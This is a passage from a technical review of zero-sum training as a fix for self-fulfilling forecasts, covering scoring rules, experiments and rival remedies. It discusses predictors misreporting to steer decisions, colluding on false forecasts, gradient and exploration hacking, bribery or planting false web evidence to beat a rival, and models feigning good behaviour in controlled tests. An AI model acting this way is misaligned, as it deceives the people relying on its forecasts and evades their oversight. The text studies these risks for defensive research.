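The remark is right about random noise, but the table above shows that under the averaging rule, a predictor with information about where the other one errs can turn a one-point error into a very bad decision.

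Even under the optimistic rule, how much a 10-point loss matters depends on the decision. Such a loss is tolerable in a choice between restaurants but may not be in a choice that affects the chance of a disaster. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a single expert who has a personal stake in the decision, such as a division head who forecasts demand for a product that would increase the division's influence. For cases where the decision maker knows the expert's stake only roughly, Boutilier derives separate limits on the expert's incentive to misreport, the size of the misreport, and the decision maker's loss. The first two limits depend on how sharply the scoring curve bends, and the third depends on the decision maker's own utilities.

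A better-informed predictor resembles this expert, because its rival's error gives it a stake in the decision. Boutilier compensates the expert for that stake, but to do the same here, the trainer would have to know the rival's error on every action, and would therefore already know the true probabilities. Boutilier's limit on the misreport doesn't apply here either, because it assumes a forecast of a single quantity, such as demand, which the decision maker can check whatever they decide, and conditional forecasts for rejected actions can't be checked.

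*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows how a trainer could stop a small incentive from affecting the decision. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least some known amount, the trainer can reward the predictor for the utility obtained and add an accuracy score too small to outweigh that difference. The zero-sum score includes no reward for utility, and adding one would require the trainer to rate outcomes, which Hudson wanted to avoid.

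### A rival with a blind spot

An example from 2023, when the proposal first appeared, has two models predict how a user will rate films. One makes personalised forecasts for every film. The other does nearly as well on most films but always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The first model gains whenever the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, because only it can forecast that rating.

Suppose the user has a 60% chance of enjoying *Pulp Fiction* and a 90% chance of enjoying another film. Both models forecast the second figure correctly, but the weaker one gives *Pulp Fiction* a 1% chance. The stronger model can report 91% for *Pulp Fiction*, so that an optimistic user picks it. This exaggeration lowers the stronger model's expected log score by 0.35, but the weaker model's error lowers its own by 2.09, so the stronger model finishes 1.75 ahead. Both of the theorem's guarantees fail,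 because the user watches the worse film and the stronger model's forecast for it is 31 percentage points too high.

The weaker model would lose from this choice, so it has an incentive to steer the user toward a different one, but only if it detects that its own forecast is bad. It may also be unable to do so, because an optimistic user ignores its low forecast.

Training might close the gap between the models. Each time the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, the weaker model receives a large penalty and an example to learn from, so the stronger model's steering helps remove its own advantage. If the models start out equal and train together, competition may keep them roughly equal. This argument is plausible for mistakes that a model can correct after a few examples. It gives little reassurance if the models stop learning before release, or if the first example would be a catastrophe.

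Hudson also hopes that models of similar ability will have similar beliefs. A model would then have to guess where its rival was wrong, and the small possible gain might not justify the risk. Hudson regards this as a stopgap and does not expect it to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

### When each predictor knows something different

Two equally skilled predictors can still hold different information. This creates a problem even if neither tries to steer the decision, because the decision maker's choice of action reveals something about what the other predictor reported.

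Suppose a doctor knows that the standard treatment works for 52% of patients and asks two predictors about a new one. The new treatment is equally likely to be sound, with an 80% success rate, or flawed, with a 20% success rate. Each predictor privately sees the result of a separate test that is right 70% of the time. A favourable result alone implies a 62% chance of success, and an unfavourable one implies 38%. The doctor uses the new treatment if the more favourable forecast is above 52%. Otherwise, the doctor uses the standard treatment and both predictors score zero.

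A predictor with an unfavourable test believes the chance is 38%. But its low forecast will count only if the doctor uses the new treatment, which happens only if the other predictor's test was favourable. The two tests would then cancel out, leaving a 50% chance. The predictor therefore does best to report 50% rather than the 38% it believes.

| Test results | Chance of success given both tests | Reports | Treatment used |
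|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 71% | 62% and 62% | New |
| One of each | 50% | 62% and 50% | New |
| Both unfavourable | 29% | 50% and 50% | Standard |

These reports are an equilibrium under the log score. When the tests disagree, the doctor relies on a forecast of 62% and uses the new treatment, which the combined evidence puts at 50%, slightly worse than the standard one. When both tests are favourable, the doctor underestimates the new treatment, because neither report includes the other predictor's evidence. A doctor who understood the example could work out the test results from the reports and choose correctly. But that would in effect be a different decision rule, and if the predictors expected it, their best reports could change.

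Hudson identifies this as a major obstacle. Each predictor has a reason to report what it would believe if the decision maker chose the action, instead of what it believes now. Hudson searched at length for a scoring rule and decision rule that would keep the predictors honest despite private information, and came to doubt that any exist. In a project report on Manifund, a website for funding research, Hudson describes this as the one intended result the project did not achieve, and considers a solution unlikely without unrealistic further assumptions. The conference version suggests studying how the predictors' regret changes as they learn one another's information.

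According to the same project report, giving the predictors different information made no difference in the toy experiments, which is encouraging but limited evidence. In the published experiments, the differences between the predictors come from randomly switching off parts of a single model, so neither prediction has a lasting advantage on any particular action.

### Repeated public forecasts

Hudson conjectures that repeated forecasting could solve the problem of private information. Suppose the predictors start from the same prior beliefs, receive private evidence, and then repeatedly publish their forecasts. According to the conjecture, some scoring rule and decision rule would make their forecasts converge on what someone with all the evidence would believe. The conjecture is inspired by Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly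 continue to disagree.

In the medical example, honest predictors would need only two rounds. If one announced 62% and the other 38%, each could infer the other's test result. Both would then report 50%, and the doctor would correctly use the standard treatment.

A predictor may gain by misleading its rival in an early round. Suppose the doctor scores only the final forecasts, and a predictor with an unfavourable test announces 62% in the first round. A rival with a favourable test would conclude that both tests were favourable and raise its forecast to 71%. The doctor would use the new treatment, and the first predictor could then report the true 50% and gain 0.094. If the rival's test was also unfavourable, the rival would move its forecast to 50%, the doctor would use the standard treatment, and the first predictor would lose nothing. The conjecture requires only that some rule prevents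 this, but nobody appears to have found one or proved that none exists.

Learning systems can combine private information when the decision maker is willing to choose at random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulates agents that each see part of the information relevant to a repeated choice. Under strictly proper decision scores, the agents learned as efficiently as one agent that saw everything. Under deterministic decision scoring rules, which do not reward honesty, the dynamics were more complex. This suggests that learners can pool what they know, but under a rule that requires random choice, which a decision maker may be unwilling to accept when some actions are very bad.

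We could also give each piece of information to two predictors and score each against its equally informed partner. Hudson applied a version of this idea to decision markets, in which traders bet on the outcomes of each action. He reported that such markets can avoid performative prediction, but cut the result from the paper for space. Pairing removes a trader's advantage from knowing more than its opponent, although a trader could still learn something from the decision maker's choice of action.

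### Copies of one model

The simplest way to make two predictors equal is to use the same model twice. This also avoids most of the compute needed to train a second model, which would roughly double the total. Similarity between the predictors is desirable here, though designers of other adversarial methods often worry that related models will behave too similarly. Using a rival that takes less compute could make the predictors unequal. For example, an earlier saved version of the model will usually be less accurate, and the current version will gain most from the actions it has learned most about since that version was saved.

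Copies of a model share its mistakes as well as its knowledge. The main theorem still applies to their shared beliefs, so in equilibrium the decision maker takes the action those beliefs favour and receives a forecast that matches them. Competition between copies can therefore prevent the model from misreporting its beliefs, but it can't make them more accurate.

A reader of the 2023 proposal suggested making the copies slightly different. If the model uses a list of 1,000 film ratings, for example, the trainer could randomly alter ten of them separately for each copy. Each copy would make some errors, but neither could expect to be better than the other on any particular film. A copy must not be able to tell which of its inputs the trainer changed, or it would have private information again. The trainer could also disturb the model's internal activations. Hudson worried that a small disturbance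 could cause a sudden large change in a forecast, and that a model that anticipated this might distort its predictions.

How a copy reasons about its twin may matter even more. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. A copy that follows it treats its twin's report as fixed, so the usual argument applies and honesty is best. A different copy might reason that its twin runs the same computation and will therefore report whatever it reports. The two scores would then always cancel:

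s(p_a, q_a) − s(p_a, q_a) = 0.

This copy's expected reward is zero whether it tells the truth or lies. Since it has no incentive to do either, any slight preference about the outcome could determine what it reports.

The incentive to report honestly disappears only if the copy is certain that its twin will match its report. Suppose the copy assigns probability c to its twin repeating its report and 1 − c to its twin reporting honestly. The expected penalty for a false report about the best action is then (1 − c) times the usual penalty, provided the honest twin's forecast is enough to get that action chosen. In the two-action example, the penalty for understating action 1 as 20% is normally 0.223, but it falls to 0.0022 if c is 99%. Honest reporting is still optimal, but a weak competing incentive could now outweigh it.

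Hudson treats the choice of decision theory as an open problem. Developers would need to ensure that a model follows causal decision theory and keeps following it. A stop-gradient on the twin's prediction treats that prediction as fixed, as causal decision theory does. But it affects only how training updates the model, and a model capable of reasoning about its twin could still reach its own conclusions after release.

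### Collusion

The zero-sum score assumes that the models optimize for their scores. Two models with a different objective could coordinate on a false prediction, such as reporting 20% for action 1 in the two-action example. Each would still score zero, so neither would be penalized.

The score gives the two models no incentive to make such an agreement, and either could gain 0.223 by breaking it. The agreement would hold only if both models had another goal that outweighed this gain.

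The 2023 proposal argues that such goals are less likely to develop under zero-sum training. Two models that secretly cooperated throughout training would probably need long-term plans, and training would not reward them for influencing future inputs. This argument is about what training rewards, so it cannot rule out a goal that the models acquired earlier.

A commenter on the proposal replied more directly that gradient training would remove collusion. If a model regularly gives up score to protect an agreement, training should adjust it until it stops, so collusion could survive only if it were rare or brief. To keep colluding under supervised training, a model would have to influence how training changes its parameters (gradient hacking). Under reinforcement learning, it could instead avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward (exploration hacking).

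The reply is strong when the data show that a report is false. But if both models understate how good action 1 is, the decision maker never takes it, and training includes no outcomes that contradict them. A slightly more accurate report would not improve either model's score, so ordinary training could leave both forecasts wrong even without gradient hacking. Training can correct them only if the decision maker sometimes takes action 1.

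### Predictors that can also act

So far the predictors have influenced the world only through their forecasts. A predictor that can also act in other ways could cause an event that its rival did not foresee. Suppose everyone expects Bob to win an election. A predictor could bribe him to withdraw, forecast a victory for Alice, and beat its rival if the rival still expected Bob to win.

Zero-sum scoring can strengthen this incentive. Suppose Bob has a 90% chance of winning and the rival predictor forecasts 90%. A predictor that makes one result certain and forecasts it with certainty gains the following amounts over forecasting honestly without interfering.

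| Result the predictor brings about | Gain on the log score alone | Gain on the zero-sum log score |
|---|---|---|
| Bob wins | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| Alice wins | 0.325 | 2.303 |

An ordinary accuracy score rewards the predictor equally for making either outcome certain, so the predictor would presumably choose whichever is easier to arrange. Under the zero-sum score, it gains 22 times as much from the outcome its rival considered unlikely. The proposal is meant to remove the reward for making the world predictable, but if a predictor can influence outcomes by means other than its predictions, the score rewards it for surprising its rival.

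The gain disappears if the rival foresees the interference, since both would then forecast Alice's victory. But to be equally informed, each predictor would now have to know the other's plans, and a predictor that intends to bribe a candidate has a strong incentive to hide it. A copy of the same model might guess the plan, but only if it knew that the other copy had the opportunity to act.

A predictor could also gain by making its rival's forecasts worse. An ordinary score doesn't depend on another forecaster's accuracy, but under the zero-sum score a predictor gains from any error it causes its rival to make on the chosen action. For instance, if both models search the same web pages for evidence, a model that could edit those pages would benefit from planting false information. A model that optimized for future scores could also gain by causing more questions to be asked on subjects where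 its rival was weak.

Hudson replies that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions. This is a good reason to keep a predictor's abilities narrow, but developers increasingly give models tools to gather evidence, and some of those tools can also change the world. Boutilier cites earlier work on scoring rules by Shi and colleagues, which considers experts who can act after making a forecast to change the probabilities of the outcomes. For such experts, a scoring rule must discourage harmful acts as well as false reports, and subtracting a rival's score does not do that.

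## The game as a training loss, and what the experiments found

The proofs describe predictors that always choose the report with the highest expected score. A neural network's reports depend on parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. To train a network on the zero-sum game, the trainer has to compute how a small change in each parameter would change the score.

### Two parts of the gradient

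Suppose the decision maker chooses at random and takes action a with probability π_a, which depends on the forecasts. A lone predictor's expected score is then

J = Σ_a π_a × s(p_a, q_a).

Training follows the gradient of J, which records how fast J changes with each parameter. (Developers usually speak of lowering a loss, which is J with its sign reversed.) By the product rule, the gradient has two parts:

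∇J = Σ_a π_a ∇s(p_a, q_a) + Σ_a s(p_a, q_a) ∇π_a.

The first sum, the forecast term, treats the decision maker's choice as fixed and makes the forecasts more accurate, mainly for the actions the decision maker is likely to take. The second sum, the choice term, brings the steering incentive into training. It treats the accuracy of each forecast as fixed and makes the decision maker more likely to take the actions on which the predictor scores well.

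In the two-action example, the good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. Suppose the model correctly forecasts 25% for action 2 and gives a forecast x for action 1. The decision maker uses a softmax, a standard formula that makes an action more likely the better it looks. Here it takes action 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 0.25)/0.05)).

The table shows how fast the expected log score changes as x rises. Training raises x where the total is positive and lowers it where the total is negative.

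| Forecast for action 1 | Chance of taking action 1 | Forecast term | Choice term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.3% | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.40 | 95.3% | +0.40 | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| 0.30 | 73.1% | +0.70 | −0.86 | −0.16 |
| 0.20 | 26.9% | +0.50 | −1.39 | −0.89 |
| 0.10 | 4.7% | +0.21 | −0.58 | −0.37 |

A forecast that starts at 40% climbs to about 49.5% and stays there, so the bias is tiny. But a forecast that starts below about 32% falls to a little under 2%. The error reinforces itself because a worse forecast for action 1 earns a lower score, which makes it more valuable to keep the decision maker away from that action.

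With a rival whose forecasts are r_a, the gradient becomes

Σ_a π_a ∇s(p_a, q_a) + Σ_a [s(p_a, q_a) − s(r_a, q_a)] ∇π_a.

The trainer puts a stop-gradient on the rival's forecasts. The forecast term has the same form as before, but the choice term now depends only on how far the predictor beats its rival on each action.

In the exact version, the rival is a frozen copy of the model that makes identical predictions. The bracket is then zero for every action, so the choice term disappears and only the forecast column of the table would remain. That column is positive whenever x is below 0.50, so the forecast rises to the truth from any starting point.

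A model can learn from a score that is always zero because the gradient measures how the score would change if the model's forecast changed slightly while the copy's stayed the same. A slightly better forecast would win.

The resulting gradient is the same as that of an ordinary accuracy score with a stop-gradient on the choice probabilities π_a. Hudson says the two methods "produce nearly identical gradients". In the formula the gradients are exactly identical, so any difference must come from the details of a particular training run.

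The dropout version uses two slightly different predictions. Dropout is a common technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. The trainer runs the same model twice with different units switched off, then updates it on each prediction while treating the other as a constant. The choice term now returns and favours actions on which one prediction happens to beat the other.

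Suppose the two predictions for action 1 are 12% and 8%, both far below the true 50%, and both predictions for action 2 are correct. An optimistic decision maker believes the 12% and takes action 1 about 7% of the time. For the 12% prediction, the forecast term is +0.25 and the choice term is +0.23, so the choice term nearly doubles the correction. The choice term is positive because this prediction gains whenever the decision maker takes action 1. If both predictions were too high instead, the decision maker would believe the higher, less accurate one, and the choice term would lower that prediction.

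When two predictions disagree about a single action and err in the same direction, the choice term moves the forecast for that action towards the truth. It also distorts forecasts for the other actions, since a prediction that leads on action 1 benefits if action 2 looks worse. Which prediction leads is random, so these distortions should mostly cancel over many steps. With two separately trained models, one model could lead on the same action throughout training, and the distortions would not cancel.

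### What a stop-gradient leaves unchanged

Even if the exact version gives the same gradient as a stop-gradient on the choice, the rival may still be needed, depending on what kind of model the training produces.

Ordinary training treats the outcomes as fixed. Treutlein and Hudson trace this to the order of two steps. If the trainer waits for the outcome of a published forecast and then differentiates the score, the gradient omits the forecast's effect on the outcome. The gradient includes that effect only if the trainer first calculates the expected score, taking the effect into account, and then differentiates. Averaging over a batch of observed outcomes, or over all past ones, also omits the effect.

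Such training can also converge where plain retraining does not. In plain retraining, a modeller keeps publishing the last observed frequency, which converges on a fixed point only if a small change in the forecast moves the true chance up or down by less than that change. Gradient training with small enough steps also converges when the public reacts strongly against the forecast. Suppose the true chance is 1.4 − 1.5p for middling forecasts p, as it might be for congestion on a road that drivers avoid when congestion is forecast. The fixed point is 56%. A modeller who starts at 60% and publishes each observed frequency goes to 50%, then 65%, then 42.5%. One who moves a fifth of the way towards the observed frequency each time goes to 58%, then 57%, then 56.5%.

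Several common training methods lack this protection. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a policy gradient, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward, optimises the forecast together with its effect. Q-learning does the same if it learns an average score for each possible forecast. A search over training settings can do so too, if developers keep the settings with the best total score on outcomes that the forecasts influenced. A developer could therefore train every model with a stop-gradient or a zero-sum loss and still bring the incentive back by keeping the model with the best raw accuracy after release.

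This matters for the forecasting language models described earlier, because reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward would also reward them for influencing the outcomes of live questions. Treutlein and Hudson mention decoupled approval as a possible remedy. In this method, the trainer samples the output that affects the world separately from the output that gets evaluated, for example by publishing one sampled forecast and scoring another.

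Even when a stop-gradient works as intended, it controls only how training changes the model. Suppose the trained model lists candidate forecasts, estimates the score each would earn once people had reacted, and reports the one with the highest estimate. In the first worked example, it would still report 0.82 instead of the honest 0.60, because the stop-gradient doesn't change either forecast's expected score.

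Scoring the model zero-sum against an honest rival that reads the public forecast reverses the ranking, so the same search now leads to the honest forecast. This is the main reason to change the objective even when a stop-gradient would give the same updates. If the rival is a copy of the model, the argument also requires the model to treat the copy's prediction as fixed, as discussed in the previous section.

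The argument also assumes that the model has adopted the training score as its own goal. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations. They also describe a more hopeful case, where a model trained on historical data learns to match its forecasts to its beliefs but never learns to optimise outcomes, because optimising them didn't help in training.

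A small network that only maps inputs to forecasts does no such search, so in an experiment with such networks the exact version should behave just like a stop-gradient. It might still have an advantage in a more capable model.

### Hudson's toy environment

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A neural network with random parameters defines the true probability of each outcome, given the context and an action. The predictor is a second network trained to match these probabilities. Each of its predictions consists of 64 probabilities, one for each pair of action and outcome.

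The decision maker has a randomly generated utility function. It calculates each action's expected utility from the most favourable forecast, then chooses with a softmax. The predictor's loss is cross-entropy, and the training code backpropagates through the forecast's effect on the choice. Hudson calls this the simplest way to produce performative prediction in a toy environment.

The softmax is important because if the decision maker always took the best-looking action, a tiny change in a forecast would almost never change the decision, and the choice term would be zero nearly everywhere. The softmax also gives every action some chance of being chosen, so the experiments are closer to Hudson's theorem on random choice, which predicts honest forecasts for all eight actions, than to the main theorem, in which the decision maker never takes an action that looks worse.

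When every action has a chance of being chosen, a trainer can also use the remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed for a single predictor. The simulation computes the choice probabilities, so a trainer could use them to weight the scores as the remedy requires, which would remove the choice term. Neither of Hudson's two main experiments tests this remedy, so they can't show whether training against a rival does better than the simpler correction when both are available.

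Hudson measures accuracy in two ways. Performative accuracy weights the forecast for each action by the chance that the decision maker takes it, as J does. The other measure weights all eight actions equally. The two-action example with the softmax described above shows why both are needed.

| Forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | Performative accuracy (log score) | Equal-weight accuracy (log score) | Chance of a good outcome |
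|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | −0.692 | −0.628 | 49.8% |
| 2% and 25% (biased) | −0.576 | −1.264 | 25.2% |

The biased model looks better to anyone who checks only its forecasts for the actions the decision maker took. Its forecasts for the other actions are worse, and so are the decision maker's results.

### Experiment 1: training from scratch

The first experiment compares training a new model with no intervention, with the exact version, and with the dropout version. Hudson applied dropout to all three so that dropout alone could not explain any difference between them.

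With no intervention, performative accuracy improved more than under either zero-sum method, but equal-weight accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's utility stopped improving when the two measures diverged. The small table above shows the same pattern. The two zero-sum versions performed very similarly. Each improved on both measures of accuracy, and utility kept rising to a higher level. According to the error bars in the conference version, each differed significantly from the model with no intervention in accuracy and utility.

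The paper shows these results in graphs and describes them in the text without giving numbers, so a reader learns the direction of each effect but not how much utility the decision maker lost.

In the zero-sum runs, performative accuracy was slightly higher than equal-weight accuracy, even though zero-sum training does not reward steering. Hudson explains that actions with high utility tended to have more extreme distributions, which makes sense when utilities are random. An action that spreads its probability evenly over eight outcomes has an average expected utility, so only an action that concentrates its probability on a few good outcomes can have a very high one.

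The environment may understate the harm of steering because the decision maker's best actions in it are often easy to predict. In the two-action example, as in many real choices between a promising but uncertain option and a reliably poor one, the better action is harder to predict.

Much of the result was predictable from the gradient. The training code put a choice term into the loss of the untreated model, so some bias was almost certain to appear. The exact version has no choice term, so it lacked this source of bias. The algebra doesn't settle how large the bias becomes. In the experiment it grew throughout training, whereas in the two-action example it stays small when the forecast starts near the truth. Hudson gives the same reason for this growth as above, and adds that the gradient also discourages corrections that would make a badly forecast action more likely to be chosen.

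The dropout result is more informative than the exact one because that version keeps a choice term, which could have caused harm but did not. But both predictions came from the same model and neither could stay ahead for long, so the result gives little evidence about two separately trained models. In the discussion of *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, one of the proposal's authors warned that two models might start far apart, depending on their initialisation, and that nobody knew how small the gap had to be for the method to work. That question does not arise when one model is trained against itself.

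### Experiment 2: removing a bias already learned

The second experiment tests how well further training can remove bias from a model that has already become biased. Hudson compares the exact version, the dropout version, and ordinary training with a stop-gradient on the decision maker's choice. The last amounts to training on historical data, where no forecast can affect its own outcome.

The exact version performed much like the stop-gradient, as the formula implies. The dropout version removed the bias faster, levelled off at higher accuracy, and gave the decision maker higher utility.

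A biased model is hard to correct because the forecast term weights each action by its chance of being chosen. In the two-action example, once the forecast for action 1 falls to 2%, the decision maker takes that action about 1% of the time, so the forecast gets about 1% of the correction it would get if the decision maker always took it. A stop-gradient removes the incentive to keep the forecast low but doesn't change this weighting.

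Hudson offers two speculative explanations for the dropout version's advantage. The conference paper suggests that small differences between the predictions give the more accurate predictor an incentive to get the neglected action chosen, which gets the gradient unstuck. The preprint instead suggests that the decision maker selects a wider range of actions during training.

The earlier pair of predictions, 12% and 8%, illustrates both explanations. The choice term of +0.23 is the incentive described in the conference version. The wider selection comes from optimism. The decision maker would take action 1 in 4.7% of cases if both predictions were 10%, but it takes action 1 in 6.9% of cases with the 12% and 8% pair, so the neglected forecast gets more training even without the incentive. A further run could separate the two explanations by showing the decision maker two dropout predictions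 but putting a stop-gradient on its choice, which would keep the wider selection and remove the incentive.

Hudson describes the dropout version as making an update for each of the two predictions. If the other methods made only one update per step, the extra training could also explain some of the speed, though it would not obviously explain why accuracy levelled off higher.

The statistical evidence for the dropout version's advantage is mixed. Based on the error bars, it differs significantly from the stop-gradient but not from the exact version. The exact version and the stop-gradient should be nearly the same method, so dropout is unlikely to beat only one of them. More likely, the advantage is too small, or the runs too few, to show clearly in both comparisons.

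Hudson claims in the introduction to the conference version that zero-sum training removes bias faster and more fully than directly removing the incentive does. This evidence supports the claim only for the dropout version.

### Robustness checks

Hudson repeated the experiments with five changes and reports no major difference in the results:

- The decision maker averages the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one.
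- Only actions with above-median expected utility have a chance of being chosen.
- The Brier score replaces the log score.
- The zero-sum score compares more than two predictions from the model.
- The model first trains on historical data.

The change to the median is the most useful for judging the theory. With eight actions, it excludes the bottom four, so the decision maker no longer has to risk the worst options. Unlike the earlier rule based on the average, the median rule always keeps the top four, and a forecast for an excluded action cannot change that group unless the action joins it. Ignoring ties, the rule therefore meets all three conditions of Hudson's theorem on random choice.

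The proofs don't cover the change to averaging, because that theorem assumes an optimistic decision maker. When the decision maker averages predictions of 12% and 8%, the choice term is +0.08 for the more accurate prediction and −0.08 for the other. In the dropout version, both predictions come from the same parameters, so the two effects should largely cancel. Averaging also removes the boost that optimism gives to neglected actions. If the dropout version kept its lead in the second experiment when the decision maker averaged the forecasts, neither of Hudson's explanations would be enough in its simple form.

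In the project report on Manifund, Hudson also says that the results hold when the predictors have access to different information, but the published list of checks does not include this one. The claim may refer to the dropout version, which Hudson's paper describes as evidence about predictors that disagree because they have different information. If so, it covers only a mild case. Switching off random units gives each prediction a different random error at every step, whereas in the doctor's example from the previous section, each predictor had a test result that the other never saw.

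### From toy networks to large models

None of the experiments uses a language model, real data or a human decision maker. The conference version of the paper calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real-world data. Rubi Hudson's author page on ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists nothing after that paper. Other researchers may have replicated the experiments, which would take little work or computing because Hudson published the code and the networks appear to be small.

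Hudson is unenthusiastic about larger experiments because the theory concerns models that pursue accuracy as a goal more deliberately than those available when Hudson wrote. Tests on existing models could therefore reveal only a limited amount, though they might still uncover problems that don't appear in small networks. Comparing the exact version with the stop-gradient version supports Hudson's view, because the two should differ only in a model that compares its own possible forecasts. A larger network would not test that difference unless it also learned to make such comparisons.

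Hudson sees a stronger case for an experiment that would draw attention to the problem. Researchers would produce a biased predictor using population-based training, the method that brought out hidden incentives in the 2020 simulations. They would then ask people to rate actions based on its forecasts and train a second model on the ratings. If Hudson is right, the second model would learn to propose actions with predictable results instead of actions that people prefer. The experiment would also avoid a weakness of the existing ones, because the bias would emerge from selection and not from a gradient that the researchers deliberately ran through the decision.

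Applying the method to large models would require a source of training decisions. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of existing text, where its predictions don't affect what comes next. Hudson doubts that such data can teach a model how to behave when its predictions do have effects. Collecting enough human decisions would be too expensive, so Hudson proposes mixing simulated decisions into pretraining. An older AI model would generate many simple decision problems and act as the decision maker, while the model in training would make conditional forecasts and receive a zero-sum score.

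The second experiment is relevant to a related plan, in which developers finish pretraining and then train out any bias in controlled scenarios. Hudson thinks this might work if the model is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its score on the current prediction. A model with longer-term goals would be dangerous whether or not its forecasts were biased, and it might behave well in the controlled scenarios to serve those goals.

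Under either plan, the model might learn to forecast honestly only in problems like the simulated ones. Hudson considers this a somewhat unnatural way to generalise, but nobody appears to have tested whether it happens. Developers could get some evidence by training on certain kinds of decision and measuring bias on others.

If developers train with a policy gradient, the exact version teaches the model nothing, because two identical forecasts always earn a reward of zero. The forecasts have to differ, which is easy to arrange because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Many developers already subtract the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward to make training less noisy. This subtraction does not change the incentives in its usual form, where each sample leads to its own outcome. To make the score zero-sum, developers would have to show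 all the samples to a single decision maker and score them on the one outcome that followed.

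## Other adversarial objectives, and remedies without a second player

Researchers use "adversarial" for several other training methods in which a model faces an opponent. These methods solve different problems, and most don't remove a predictor's reward for influencing outcomes.

Two proposals for supervising capable AI systems resemble zero-sum training, but their rewards depend on a person's judgement instead of the outcome of an event. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose that two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge rewards the more convincing one. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger has one model predict what a person will conclude after hearing more arguments, while an adversary earns a reward for finding arguments that shift the prediction. If a judge decides today's debate about whether there will be a recession next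 year, neither debater gains by making the economy easier to predict, but both gain by persuading the judge, even with unsound arguments. Hudson's score depends on the actual outcome, so nobody has to judge the arguments, but the predictors' influence on that outcome becomes a problem.

### Preparing for the worst case

Worst-case training replaces the rival with an imagined opponent who changes the data. The trainer looks for the model with the lowest loss after the opponent makes the most damaging change allowed within some range. This protects accuracy when the world differs from the training data, even if the model caused the difference, but the model may still be rewarded for causing such differences.

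Much research on performative prediction aims to find the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this model as typically more desirable than a stable one because its loss is never higher. It is also harder to find, since the developer has to know how the world would respond to every possible model. But it is the wrong target for a developer who wants honest forecasts, as the first worked example showed.

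Because the world's response is hard to know, Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, look for the model that does best if the true response differs from the estimated one in the worst way within a set range. To see how this affects honesty, suppose an opponent can move the true chance in the worked example by up to δ from f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Under the Brier score, the opponent does the most damage by lowering the chance when the forecast is above 50% and raising it when the forecast is below 50%.

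| Opponent's range δ | Best report | Worst-case Brier score of best report | Worst-case Brier score of honest 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.200 | −0.240 |
| 2 points | 100% | −0.220 | −0.244 |
| 4 points | 100% | −0.240 | −0.248 |
| 6 points | 50% | −0.250 | −0.252 |
| 10 points | 50% | −0.250 | −0.260 |

The predictor reports certainty against a weak opponent and 50% against a strong one. The best report jumps from one to the other when the range passes 5 points, and the honest forecast is never uniquely best. On the log score, the best report happens to equal 60% when the range is about 4.9 points, but to pick that range a trainer would already have to know how strongly the forecast affects the event.

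The trainer could instead let the opponent vary the historical data. Like a stop-gradient, this leaves the forecast's influence out of the calculation, but the resulting forecast is still not honest. If the historical frequency is 60% and the opponent can shift it by up to 5 percentage points, the forecast with the best worst-case Brier score is 55%.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses worst cases for a different purpose, to limit how badly a model can do after release. In one example, a company tests a route-planning model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. Drivers in both groups may react to the forecasts. In the worst case, the test drivers make the forecasts look right by producing the data that minimise the model's loss (a min-min problem). Everyone else then makes the forecasts wrong by producing the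 data that maximise the loss (a min-max problem).

The resulting guarantees depend on the number of test drivers and the share of them who changed their route, which is used to estimate how the whole population responds. They assume that the reaction varies continuously, but do not require a detailed model of why people react. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in a setting where forecasts of long-term unemployment help decide who gets job training. An agency's guarantee about the rest of the population weakens as it assigns more people to training because of the forecasts.

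One quantity in the paper comes close to Hudson's. If D is the data that result from releasing a model θ, and R is the expected loss, the performative excess risk is

R(D, θ) − min over θ′ of R(D, θ′).

Both terms use data that the model has already affected, so making the world easier to predict lowers both. The second term serves the same purpose as the honest rival who reads the public forecast. In the worked example, the excess risk equals the published predictor's loss in the sequential setup, so minimising it would remove the reward for influence. Rodemann and colleagues derive upper bounds on the excess risk but do not propose it as a training loss. They also study the first term alone, which still rewards influence.

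### Penalising influence directly

A trainer could also subtract a penalty for influence from the accuracy score. This requires an estimate of how likely the event would have been without the forecast. Suppose that estimate is 45% in the worked example, and the trainer multiplies the squared change in the true chance by a weight λ. The predictor's expected score is then

−0.3 + 0.1p − λ(f(p) − 0.45)².

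The best report is 70% when λ is 0.5 and 50% when λ is 1. As λ grows, the best report approaches 30%, because only a forecast of 30% keeps the true chance at 45%. A heavy penalty therefore produces a forecast that is 15 percentage points too low. A weight of two-thirds yields the honest 60%, but the trainer would need to know f to work that out.

The penalty also applies to useful warnings. In the intensive care example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%, and the unit gives it when the forecast is above 70%. The predictor would incur a large penalty for any forecast that triggers this care, because the care changes the outcome so much. The zero-sum score avoids this problem because it compares two forecasts against what actually happens, without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

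Estimating influence from records is difficult in itself. A model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so an analyst can't tell whether the features or the prediction led to the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which an analyst can separate the two, given some further assumptions:

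- The model adds randomness to its predictions, so similar people receive different ones.
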